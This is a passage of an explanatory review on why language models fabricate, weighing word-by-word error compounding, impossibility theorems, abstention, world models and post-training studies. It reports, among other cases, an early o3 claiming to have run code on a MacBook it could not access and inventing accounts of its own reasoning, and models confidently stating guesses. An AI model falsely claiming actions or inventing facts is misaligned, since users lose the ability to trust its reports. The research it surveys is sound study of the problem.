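Even with the unopened PDFs, missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. It explains why the model didn't know what a paper contained, but not why it described the contents anyway when it could have told the user that it couldn't open the file.

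## Is the design of language models itself at fault?

According to the faulty-design explanation, a program that learned from text and writes one word after another will always make things up. On this view, retrieval, lower temperatures and bigger memories haven't ended fabrication because they leave that basic design alone, and ending it will take a different kind of program. There are three arguments for this view, drawn from probability, the theory of computation, and ideas about what it takes to know something. They are independent, so a flaw in one doesn't weaken the others.

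### Do errors pile up word by word?

The argument from probability is best known from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each word has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n words is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer:

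| Error chance per word | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Making the model ten times more accurate only lets it write about ten times as much before it is equally likely to have made an error. LeCun had already argued in earlier posts, preserved on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training, including training on human feedback, can reduce the error rate e but cannot eliminate it. In the lecture, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

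The algebra is right, so the dispute is over whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a text that has gone wrong never recovers. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

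The error rate is plainly not the same everywhere. After "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO", the word "of" is nearly certain, and the risk lies in the word after it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split a text into k key words, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and n − k easy ones:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. Suppose these key words go wrong 1 percent of the time and the rest are always right. A text of 1,000 words, 90 of them key, would then be entirely correct 40 percent of the time. If every word had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, that figure would be 0.004 percent.

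That is a big improvement, but it is still exponential decay. If 9 percent of the words are key however long the text is, 10,000 words contain 900 key words, and the chance of getting them all right is about one in 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument avoids exponential decay only if the number of key words grows more slowly than the text. They offer this as a hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

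They also point out that asking a model the same mathematics question several times and taking the most common answer raised scores on one benchmark by 17.9 points. But models that can't recover from a mistake could produce the same result. If 37 percent of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread over many different answers, the right answer will still be the most common.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a 2023 study by Muru Zhang and colleagues, is often cited to support it. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime, which led the models to answer before working anything out. The models often answered wrongly and then gave a false claim as justification, such as a factor that doesn't divide the number. But when the researchers presented these claims separately, GPT-4 recognized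 87 percent as wrong and ChatGPT 67 percent. So an early error did lead to later ones, although the models could usually have caught them.

Newer models often catch their own mistakes. A model can't delete a word it has written, which *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats as the main weakness of word-by-word writing, but it can write that the previous step was wrong and try again. In LeCun's formula, the chance of being wrong can only go up, but one commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that it can go up and then come down when a model reasons at length.

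In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the first version of their 2026 article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one, although by LeCun's formula its longer text was more likely to contain an error.

Miranda suggests modeling recovery directly. At each step, a text that is on track goes off with probability e, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. Over a long text, the chance of being on track settles at

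r / (e + r)

If e is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, that is 91 percent, however long the text. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems better but reports no results. Majumdar (2026) is closer to LeCun, arguing in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that writing word by word does lower reliability, but at a rate that depends on how the words in the output are related. Even in that version, no single value of e applies to all tasks.

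To recover from a mistake, a model has to detect it. It can find a wrong factor by multiplying, but a wrong birthday contradicts nothing else in the answer. For invented facts, r may therefore be close to zero, and LeCun's assumption holds up fairly well.

His formula still can't explain most fabrications, because they turn up even in very short answers. In the figures that accompany OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini correctly answered only 24 percent of the SimpleQA questions, whose answers are names, dates or numbers. If a typical answer has five words, e would have to be about 25 percent, and at that rate the model would rarely finish a sentence without an error. The errors must come mostly from the one or two words that give the name, date or number.

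### Would writing in another order help?

If word-by-word writing were the cause, the fix would be a fluent model that produces text some other way, which is what LeCun's posts called for. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) sets out the standard defense of the existing method, which is that a product of next-word probabilities can represent any distribution over texts. The method therefore doesn't limit what a model could express in principle, but a real model makes small errors at every step and may still fail to carry out a long plan.

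Kalai and colleagues make a stronger objection. Their mathematical analysis of errors in pretraining applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whatever order the model writes in. They note that people also speak one word at a time, and nobody blames their mistakes on that. If the analysis is right, a model that drafted whole paragraphs at once would still make up people's birthdays, though the order of writing could cause other errors.

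Some people accept LeCun's explanation of the problem but not his solution. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, for example, proposes a new form of reinforcement learning for existing models.

### A proof that every model must err

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues from the theory of computation. It treats a language model as a computer program that gives an output for every input, and assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one input wrong no matter how much it has been trained.

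Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. List all the models and all the questions, and then choose the correct answers so that each model is wrong about the question with its own number:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
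| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list fails on at least one question, however long the list is. If answers aren't limited to yes and no, one can choose a correct answer to question 10 that differs from the answers of all the first ten models, and follow the same pattern for every other question. Each model then gets infinitely many questions wrong. The theorem holds for any list of models that a program could generate, which includes all existing models, regardless of their architecture or training data.

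The argument is weak where it moves from this invented world to ours. For any collection of models, there is some set of correct answers that the models fail to match, but it may not be the set that is correct in our world. One could also write a table of "correct" sums in which 2 + 3 is not 5. A pocket calculator would hallucinate by that table's standard, but that wouldn't make calculators unreliable.

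Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that are too hard for current models. One is to list every string of a given length made from two characters. At length 50, there are more than a thousand trillion. Others involve deciding whether one logical statement follows from another. These limits are real but have little to do with inventing a book title. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's abilities, and most fabrications are of that kind.

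The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. A model can fail on infinitely many questions that people very rarely ask. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after number 20 wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but a user would ask one of them only about once in a million tries.

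In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable program can make the probability of an error as low as one likes, even though it still errs on infinitely many inputs. They conclude that practical problems with fabrication come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit that the diagonal argument establishes.

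Suzuki and colleagues' program is no more realistic than the invented world it answers, because it memorizes the answer to every short question. By their formula, it would need more than 10³⁰ training examples to cover questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, and they say they don't recommend building it. Their theorem removes one reason to think language models will inevitably make things up, but it gives little reason to expect a practical fix.

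*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable in a more modest sense. A model has to generalize from past examples to new cases, and in a world that nobody has fully described, those generalizations can't be guaranteed to be correct. That seems true, but it applies to people too, and it gives no reason to replace language models with something else.

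The main theorem in Xu and colleagues' paper covers models that learn only from examples of inputs and outputs. It doesn't apply to models with access to databases, search engines, calculators or programs for logical reasoning. Most current assistants have at least some of these tools, so the theorem has limited direct bearing on them. Xu and colleagues consider such tools potentially effective remedies, and they oppose letting a model make safety-critical decisions automatically without them and human control.

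### Can a model escape by abstaining?

OpenAI has answered the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, including one on the chemical symbol for gold. The system answers what it can look up or calculate and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their earlier theorem as proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

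Xu and colleagues had already considered this reply. They agree that a model that never answers never errs, and they allow a model to decline any number of questions. But once it answers a question outside its training data, one can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. The database and calculator avoid the problem in our world by answering only questions that people have already settled.

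Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts it as a failure when a model refuses a paradoxical request, such as to write a sentence that it is incapable of writing. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, count a refusal as a sign of incompleteness. It is fair to criticize a refusal as unhelpful, but it isn't a fabrication, because the model has stated nothing false.

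*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines when a program must abstain in a standard formal system for arithmetic, where some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if any response is allowed for the rest. A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved. The limit disappears in simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a known procedure settles every statement.

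A related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues applies to systems that always answer and give equivalent answers however a question is worded. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains that such a system must be wrong infinitely often, even in basic arithmetic. A system can avoid this if it is able to say "I don't know". Current models are far from meeting the theorem's conditions, since rewording a question often changes their answer.

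These theorems set the price of perfect abstention in the worst case. The practical question is how well real models abstain, and OpenAI's own figures for SimpleQA give some idea:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that much fabrication is avoidable without a new design. But the newer model answered 48 percent of the questions and got more than half of those wrong. It was much better than o4-mini at declining to answer, but still bad at identifying which of its remaining answers were reliable.

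To abstain well, a model needs a signal that separates its true answers from its false ones. OpenAI points out that abstaining can be easier for a model that has less knowledge. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with a little has to estimate its confidence. Guo and Li's work on compressed memory suggests that the signal may sometimes not exist, because a false statement can get exactly the same score as a true one. OpenAI is right that a system can avoid fabrication by abstaining, but it has not shown that a broadly useful language model can avoid fabrication altogether.

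### Do models need facts or a picture of the world?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, objects that language models don't store facts as separate entries. A program can look up a person's birthplace in a database, correct it or find the entry empty, but none of a language model's billions of weights is an entry for a particular fact. On this view, a model mixes up facts about similar people because it never stored them separately. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and symbolic reasoning, which manipulates statements by fixed rules.

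LeCun also thinks that models lack something basic, but he thinks it is experience of the physical world. In the Harvard lecture, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text. The Decoder reports a debate in which he argued that models have no real grasp of physical reality. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind replied that they solve Olympiad mathematics problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

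LeCun's alternative is a system built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. One part estimates the current state of the world. The world model then predicts the results of various sequences of actions, and another part scores each sequence on how close it gets to the goal and whether it breaks safety rules, then picks the best. To get from an office in New York to Paris, the system would plan to reach the airport, then break that into smaller steps such as finding a taxi, and so on down to individual movements. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail, in a design LeCun calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

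This may well be a good way to build robots, but it is much less clear that it would stop fabrication. Nobody can learn what PGGB stands for by watching video, or work out a stranger's birthday from the laws of physics. A planning system could in principle compare several answers before giving one, and reject those that score badly. But to give a false birthday a bad score, it would need a way to tell that the birthday was false, which is the original problem.

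World models do well, though, on the three checks for whether an explanation steered a fix. LeCun had set out the argument years before *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) described his move from Meta to AMI, a startup that builds world models. He says he moved because of the shortcomings of language models, and someone who blamed fabrication on missing knowledge or test scoring would have had no reason to start such a company. But LeCun wants to fix much more than fabrication.

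Marcus's proposal is closer to right, because a program can detect when an explicit record is empty. OpenAI's example of a system that never hallucinates, the database with a calculator, is the sort of machine Marcus has in mind, but it is very limited. It is hard to keep its reliability while answering the huge range of questions people ask, most of which don't match any entry word for word. Once a language model has to interpret the question or put the record into prose, it can introduce errors again, as Westlaw's research tool did when it misreported cases it had correctly retrieved.

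### What the proofs of 2026 tell us

Symbolic methods have helped language models most in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines, with a symbolic program that derived the consequences. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, is a more general tool. Its software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

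A checker of this kind turns LeCun's exponent around. Suppose a model has only a 1 percent chance of finding the right next step, but the checker rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵐ

which comes to 99.3 percent after 500 attempts. The model can be wrong nearly all the time and still finish the proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Credit for the method is disputed, but that doesn't affect the proof. Even at a thousand words per agent, they wrote ten million words. A great many of those were surely wrong, but only the final proof had to be right. In November,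 Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the 1970s, with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

LeCun's position on mathematics has changed. The 2024 lecture listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting words works very well for coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, but that most of the real world is harder to predict. LeCun gave a physical example, saying that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

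Language models probably succeed at mathematics and code more because failed attempts are easy to detect reliably than because the work is predictable. Nobody could have predicted the proof of a problem that had been open for decades. The claim that models that write word by word can't carry out long, exact work is no longer tenable, at least where they have a checker.

The proofs don't settle whether models have a world model, and we can learn little from them about fabrication. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that somebody was born on 4 March. Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Legal citations fall somewhere in between, because software can quickly check whether a case exists, but no tool like Lean can confirm that it supports the lawyer's argument.

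## Does post-training teach models to sound sure when they are not?

According to the post-training explanation, the stage that turns a model into an assistant also causes fabrication, because it teaches models to answer firmly whether or not they have the information. This implies a fix that takes fairly little work, since developers can change the example answers and the rewards without building a new kind of system.

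### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known case for this explanation in a 2023 talk. His argument concerns supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that trains the model on example answers, often written by people.

The Decoder reports two of Schulman's examples. If the training set includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the model learned the answer in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from what it has stored. But if the set includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never come across *Solo*, the example teaches it to produce an answer it doesn't have. Both answers are true, so fact-checking the training set doesn't help. The people who write the answers can't avoid the problem either, because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

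Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) had already argued that a model trained to imitate people who know more than it does will guess at what it doesn't know, then continue as confidently as they would. Goldberg (2023), a computer scientist who restated Schulman's argument at length, added that there is little harm if the model merely memorizes the answer about Han Solo, but that if it generalizes from the example, it learns to make things up.

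Schulman wanted developers to include examples that express uncertainty, and then to use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. Examples can teach a model how to say "I don't know", but only feedback on its attempts can teach it when to say so. Schulman also saw a weakness in this remedy, because OpenAI's reward system predicted which of two answers people would prefer, and people go by "what's convincing, what sounds right". If they can't check an answer, they may prefer a confident invention to an honest admission of uncertainty. In another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can take the result further from what developers want.

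### Training on unfamiliar facts

A year later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question 170 times, with varied prompts and some randomness, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

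The models learned the unknown facts slowly, and accuracy fell as they did so. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on unrelated questions. For example, learning where places are could make a model worse at naming who founded a company.

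In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts. After 50 passes through the data, it correctly answered 56 percent of the questions it had originally known best. When they stopped training early, the model still got 96 percent right. Stopping after five to ten passes also avoided nearly all the harm in training sets that mixed known and unknown facts. So the experiment points more to a risk of training for too long than to an inevitable effect of fine-tuning.

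Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on true but little-known facts made models 5 to 10 percent less factual, even though all the facts had been in the pretraining text. Their proof suggests this happens because a model can learn to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) found that models' answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. A model trained to answer those examples with confident facts makes up confident answers when it doesn't know. If developers relabel the examples "I don't know", the model should learn to say that instead.

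Gekhman and colleagues tried this relabeling on a set in which half the facts were unknown. Without it, the model answered every test question and got 57 percent wrong. With it, the model answered 59 percent of the questions. Wrong answers fell to about 22 percent of all test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36 percent.

### Guessing or forgetting?

When a model becomes less accurate after learning new facts, it may have learned to guess, or the new facts may have damaged old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a small Qwen model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If the model was learning to guess, both kinds should do the same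 harm, because in both cases it is trained to give an answer it doesn't know. If it was running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should depend on the number of facts.

In fact it depended on the names. These are the results for 10,000 invented places of each kind:

| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on real places |
| --- | --- | --- |
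| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

When the model was trained on a million invented places, its score fell 39 points if the places had realistic names and no more than four if they had random codes. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that similar names share storage, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to how much the two names overlap. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which the words of a newly learned answer become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

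This is good evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't refute Schulman, because the model had answered all the test questions correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is about whether a model will respond that it doesn't know when asked questions it could never answer. Kang and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to that argument.

The forgetting also seems modest in ordinary use. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts fell by 2.6 points. With self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

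### How a model can register what it knows

A model can learn when to abstain only if something inside it distinguishes the facts it has from those it lacks. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found such a signal in two ways. They had a model write an answer, then showed it that answer and measured the probability it assigned to "True". They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its sampled answers would be right. Both methods worked reasonably well, though the second was less reliable on new kinds of questions.

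The signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which is better evidence than calibration that a model has some representation of what is true and false. A lecture at Stanford concludes from this work that a well-calibrated model must have one. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 birthdays is also calibrated, even though it doesn't know which is right.

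Later researchers looked for the signal in the model's internal activity. Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma models, they found some features that became active on names the model had facts about and others that became active on unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" features made the chat model refuse questions about well-known people, and strengthening the "familiar" ones made it invent details about people who didn't exist. They found these features using the base model, so post-training apparently made use of an existing signal.

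Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its role as an assistant, the model has a "can't answer" feature that is on by default, and recognizing a name switches it off. Claude names basketball when asked about Michael Jordan but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features by hand, it stated that Batkin played chess.

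This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the fact. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. That fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain more on nonexistent works than on obscure real ones. It also counts against a simple version of Schulman's argument, because post-training had made declining to answer Claude's default.

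In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that predict fabrication. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer itself. They then fitted a weighted sum of these contributions to predict which answers were wrong, using a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In six models, the remaining neurons made up less than 0.1 percent of the total, yet they identified wrong trivia answers with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of neurons chosen at random. On questions about invented things, accuracy reached 97 percent in one model but was only 43 percent in another, worse than chance.

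Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing the activity generally made models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged and help with harmful requests, while reducing it generally had the opposite effect. The neurons therefore seem to affect a broad tendency to go along with the user.

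The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons originate in pretraining. This is evidence that post-training is not the only cause of the errors. But a neuron that responds to unfamiliar material before post-training may affect the answer differently afterward, so the finding doesn't show which stage makes the model state its guesses as fact.

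### "The Alignment Paradox"

The most direct comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, whose tests of decoding methods were part of a larger study. They also put the same 22,267 questions, some about obscure people and works and some from quizzes, to the base versions of their five post-trained models. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they defined confidence as

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

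and counted an answer as near-certain at 95 percent or more. The last two columns below follow from their counts.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Increase | Near-certain answers that were wrong, base | Near-certain answers that were wrong, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% | 26% |
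| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% | 23% |

The increases overstate the problem, because post-training also made the models near-certain about far more of their right answers. The last two columns are a better guide. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5 percent of its near-certain answers. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

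Part of this could be a change in the scale of the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that training on human feedback worsened a model's calibration, but that raising the temperature largely restored it. Rescaling wouldn't have fixed Huang and colleagues' models, however. When they discarded the least confident fifth of the near-certain answers, accuracy on the rest rose only from 75 to 78 percent for Mistral-7B and from 74 to 79 percent for Qwen3-8B.

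Their cleanest evidence comes from Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers published the model at every stage of post-training. The base model made 63 errors with near certainty. That count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after training on preferences, and 852 after training on automatic rewards. The answers stayed about three tokens long, so length can't explain the rise.

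Huang and colleagues also read provisional predictions from each layer of the network. In most layers, the leading word was barely ahead of the runner-up. In the last few, the gap between their scores grew past 4, which makes the leading word about 55 times as likely. For one model's near-certain errors on obscure subjects, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42nd, compared with 6th on quiz questions. Post-training therefore explains why the model was so confident, but missing knowledge still explains much of why it was wrong.

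Fixes applied at answer time removed few of these errors. On LLaMA-3-8B, DoLa removed the most, at 8.3 percent. Taking the majority answer from ten samples removed 6.8 percent, and asking the model to review its answer removed 4.9 percent. Asking it to say when it was unsure removed 5.6 percent but kept only 65 percent of the correct answers. Rejecting answers with high uncertainty removed 4.8 percent, and this method is bound to miss errors the model makes with near certainty. None of these methods gives the model new information, so the results don't show how well retrieval would work.

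### How far to trust the paradox

One of the study's problems is that its tables are inconsistent. One table shows Qwen3-8B going from 50 near-certain errors to 1,768, while others show it going from 92 to 924. The tables also differ on whether the base or the post-trained models were more accurate overall. Both sets of counts show at least a tenfold increase for every model they cover, so near-certain errors probably did increase, but the size of the increase for any one model is uncertain.

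Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in near-certain errors to changes in the models' weights, but their results don't support this well. Removing the chat format reduced these errors from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B, which eliminated between half and 85 percent of the increase over the base models. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompts included an instruction and two worked examples, while the post-trained models' prompts without the chat format contained only the question. Still, post-training teaches models to respond to the chat format, and people normally use them in that format.

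The main prompts also told the models to reply with only a name, which discourages them from abstaining. The study measures confidence as a probability, which most users never see. It shows that post-training makes it harder for software to catch errors by checking probabilities. Naboulsi's finding that fabricated references rose during post-training is closer to what a user would notice.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a different source of error in larger models. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out, and asked which scientist was meant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, was wrong 24 percent of the time. In 61 percent of those errors, it answered correctly when asked separately about the deciding fact. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, it was wrong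 0.2 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues suspect that associations common in the pretraining text override the deciding fact. They couldn't inspect that text, and the simplest version of the idea failed because the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The study didn't include base models or allow abstention, so it can't show what post-training contributed. A wrong choice between two supplied names is also closer to a reasoning error than to fabrication. But the study shows that a model can have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly, which neither the missing-knowledge explanation nor Schulman's argument would predict.

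### Why did o3 make more things up?

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, models that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They were better than their predecessor, o1, at mathematics and programming. But on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, the company's own report showed them making more things up:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
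| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true ones and more false ones. The numbers are consistent with this. If both rows are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37 percent unanswered and o3 only 8 percent. But this doesn't explain why o3 had become so willing to answer, and OpenAI said it needed more research to find out. For o4-mini, it pointed to the model's size, since smaller models know less about the world.

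Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that an early version of o3 claimed to have run code on a MacBook, which it could not do. The lab suggested that rewards for correct final answers did not encourage the model to admit when it couldn't do something. It also pointed out that o3 loses its earlier reasoning between messages, so when a user asks how it reached an answer, it may invent an explanation. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, gave the New York Times a third explanation, which is that models trained intensively on one kind of task start to forget others.

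Nobody outside OpenAI can test these explanations on o3. The Tülu results give some support to the reward explanation, because near-certain errors rose by 37 percent in the stage that used automatic rewards. Long reasoning is a less likely cause. In Hu and colleagues' test, more reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 24 to 6 percent and DeepSeek's from 37 to 11 percent, although it made little difference to GPT-5.2 and Gemini. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate 65 percent lower than o3's, so training a model to reason needn't make it fabricate more.

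### Changing the training, or reading the signal

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the clearest case of a developer acting on this explanation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says post-training should get a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and cites Gekhman and colleagues for this principle. Meta's engineers took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write questions about them, and sampled several answers to each question. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they had the model write a refusal and trained it on that refusal. Llama 3 itself judged the answers, so the method depends on how accurate its judgments were.

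It does well on the three checks. Meta cites the explanation, and someone who blamed missing knowledge would have added the facts instead of a refusal. The timing check is less clear for Gekhman and colleagues' paper, which came out only two months before Meta's, but Schulman gave his talk more than a year before Meta's paper.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity try to catch errors without changing the training. Huang and colleagues found that the signal these detectors use partly survives post-training. Given one right and one wrong answer, both near-certain, a simple detector reading a model's middle layers picked out the wrong one about 77 to 81 percent of the time. Three such detectors reached only 57 to 66 percent on the scientists in Hu and colleagues' study, where chance is 50 percent.

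Even a detector with the better figures would be hard to use in a product, because it could flag more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector judges both right and wrong answers correctly 80 percent of the time. It will flag 80 of the wrong answers and 180 of the correct ones.

Huang and colleagues preferred to change the preference training. The standard method, direct preference optimization, shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer and reduces

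loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Δ is how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since this training began, and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always favors a larger Δ, even when the model knows nothing about the subject. The modified version caps βΔ, and training on a pair of answers stops once βΔ exceeds the cap. The cap is 3.8 when the original model was certain what to say, and falls toward 1.4 as its uncertainty rises.

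After eight passes through the data, a Mistral model trained this way made 1,559 near-certain errors, 35 percent fewer than the 2,409 under the standard method. But the model had made 1,615 before either kind of training, so the cap mostly prevented new errors and removed few of the old ones. After a single pass, the two methods differed by only 2.4 percent.

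## Do models guess because tests reward guessing?

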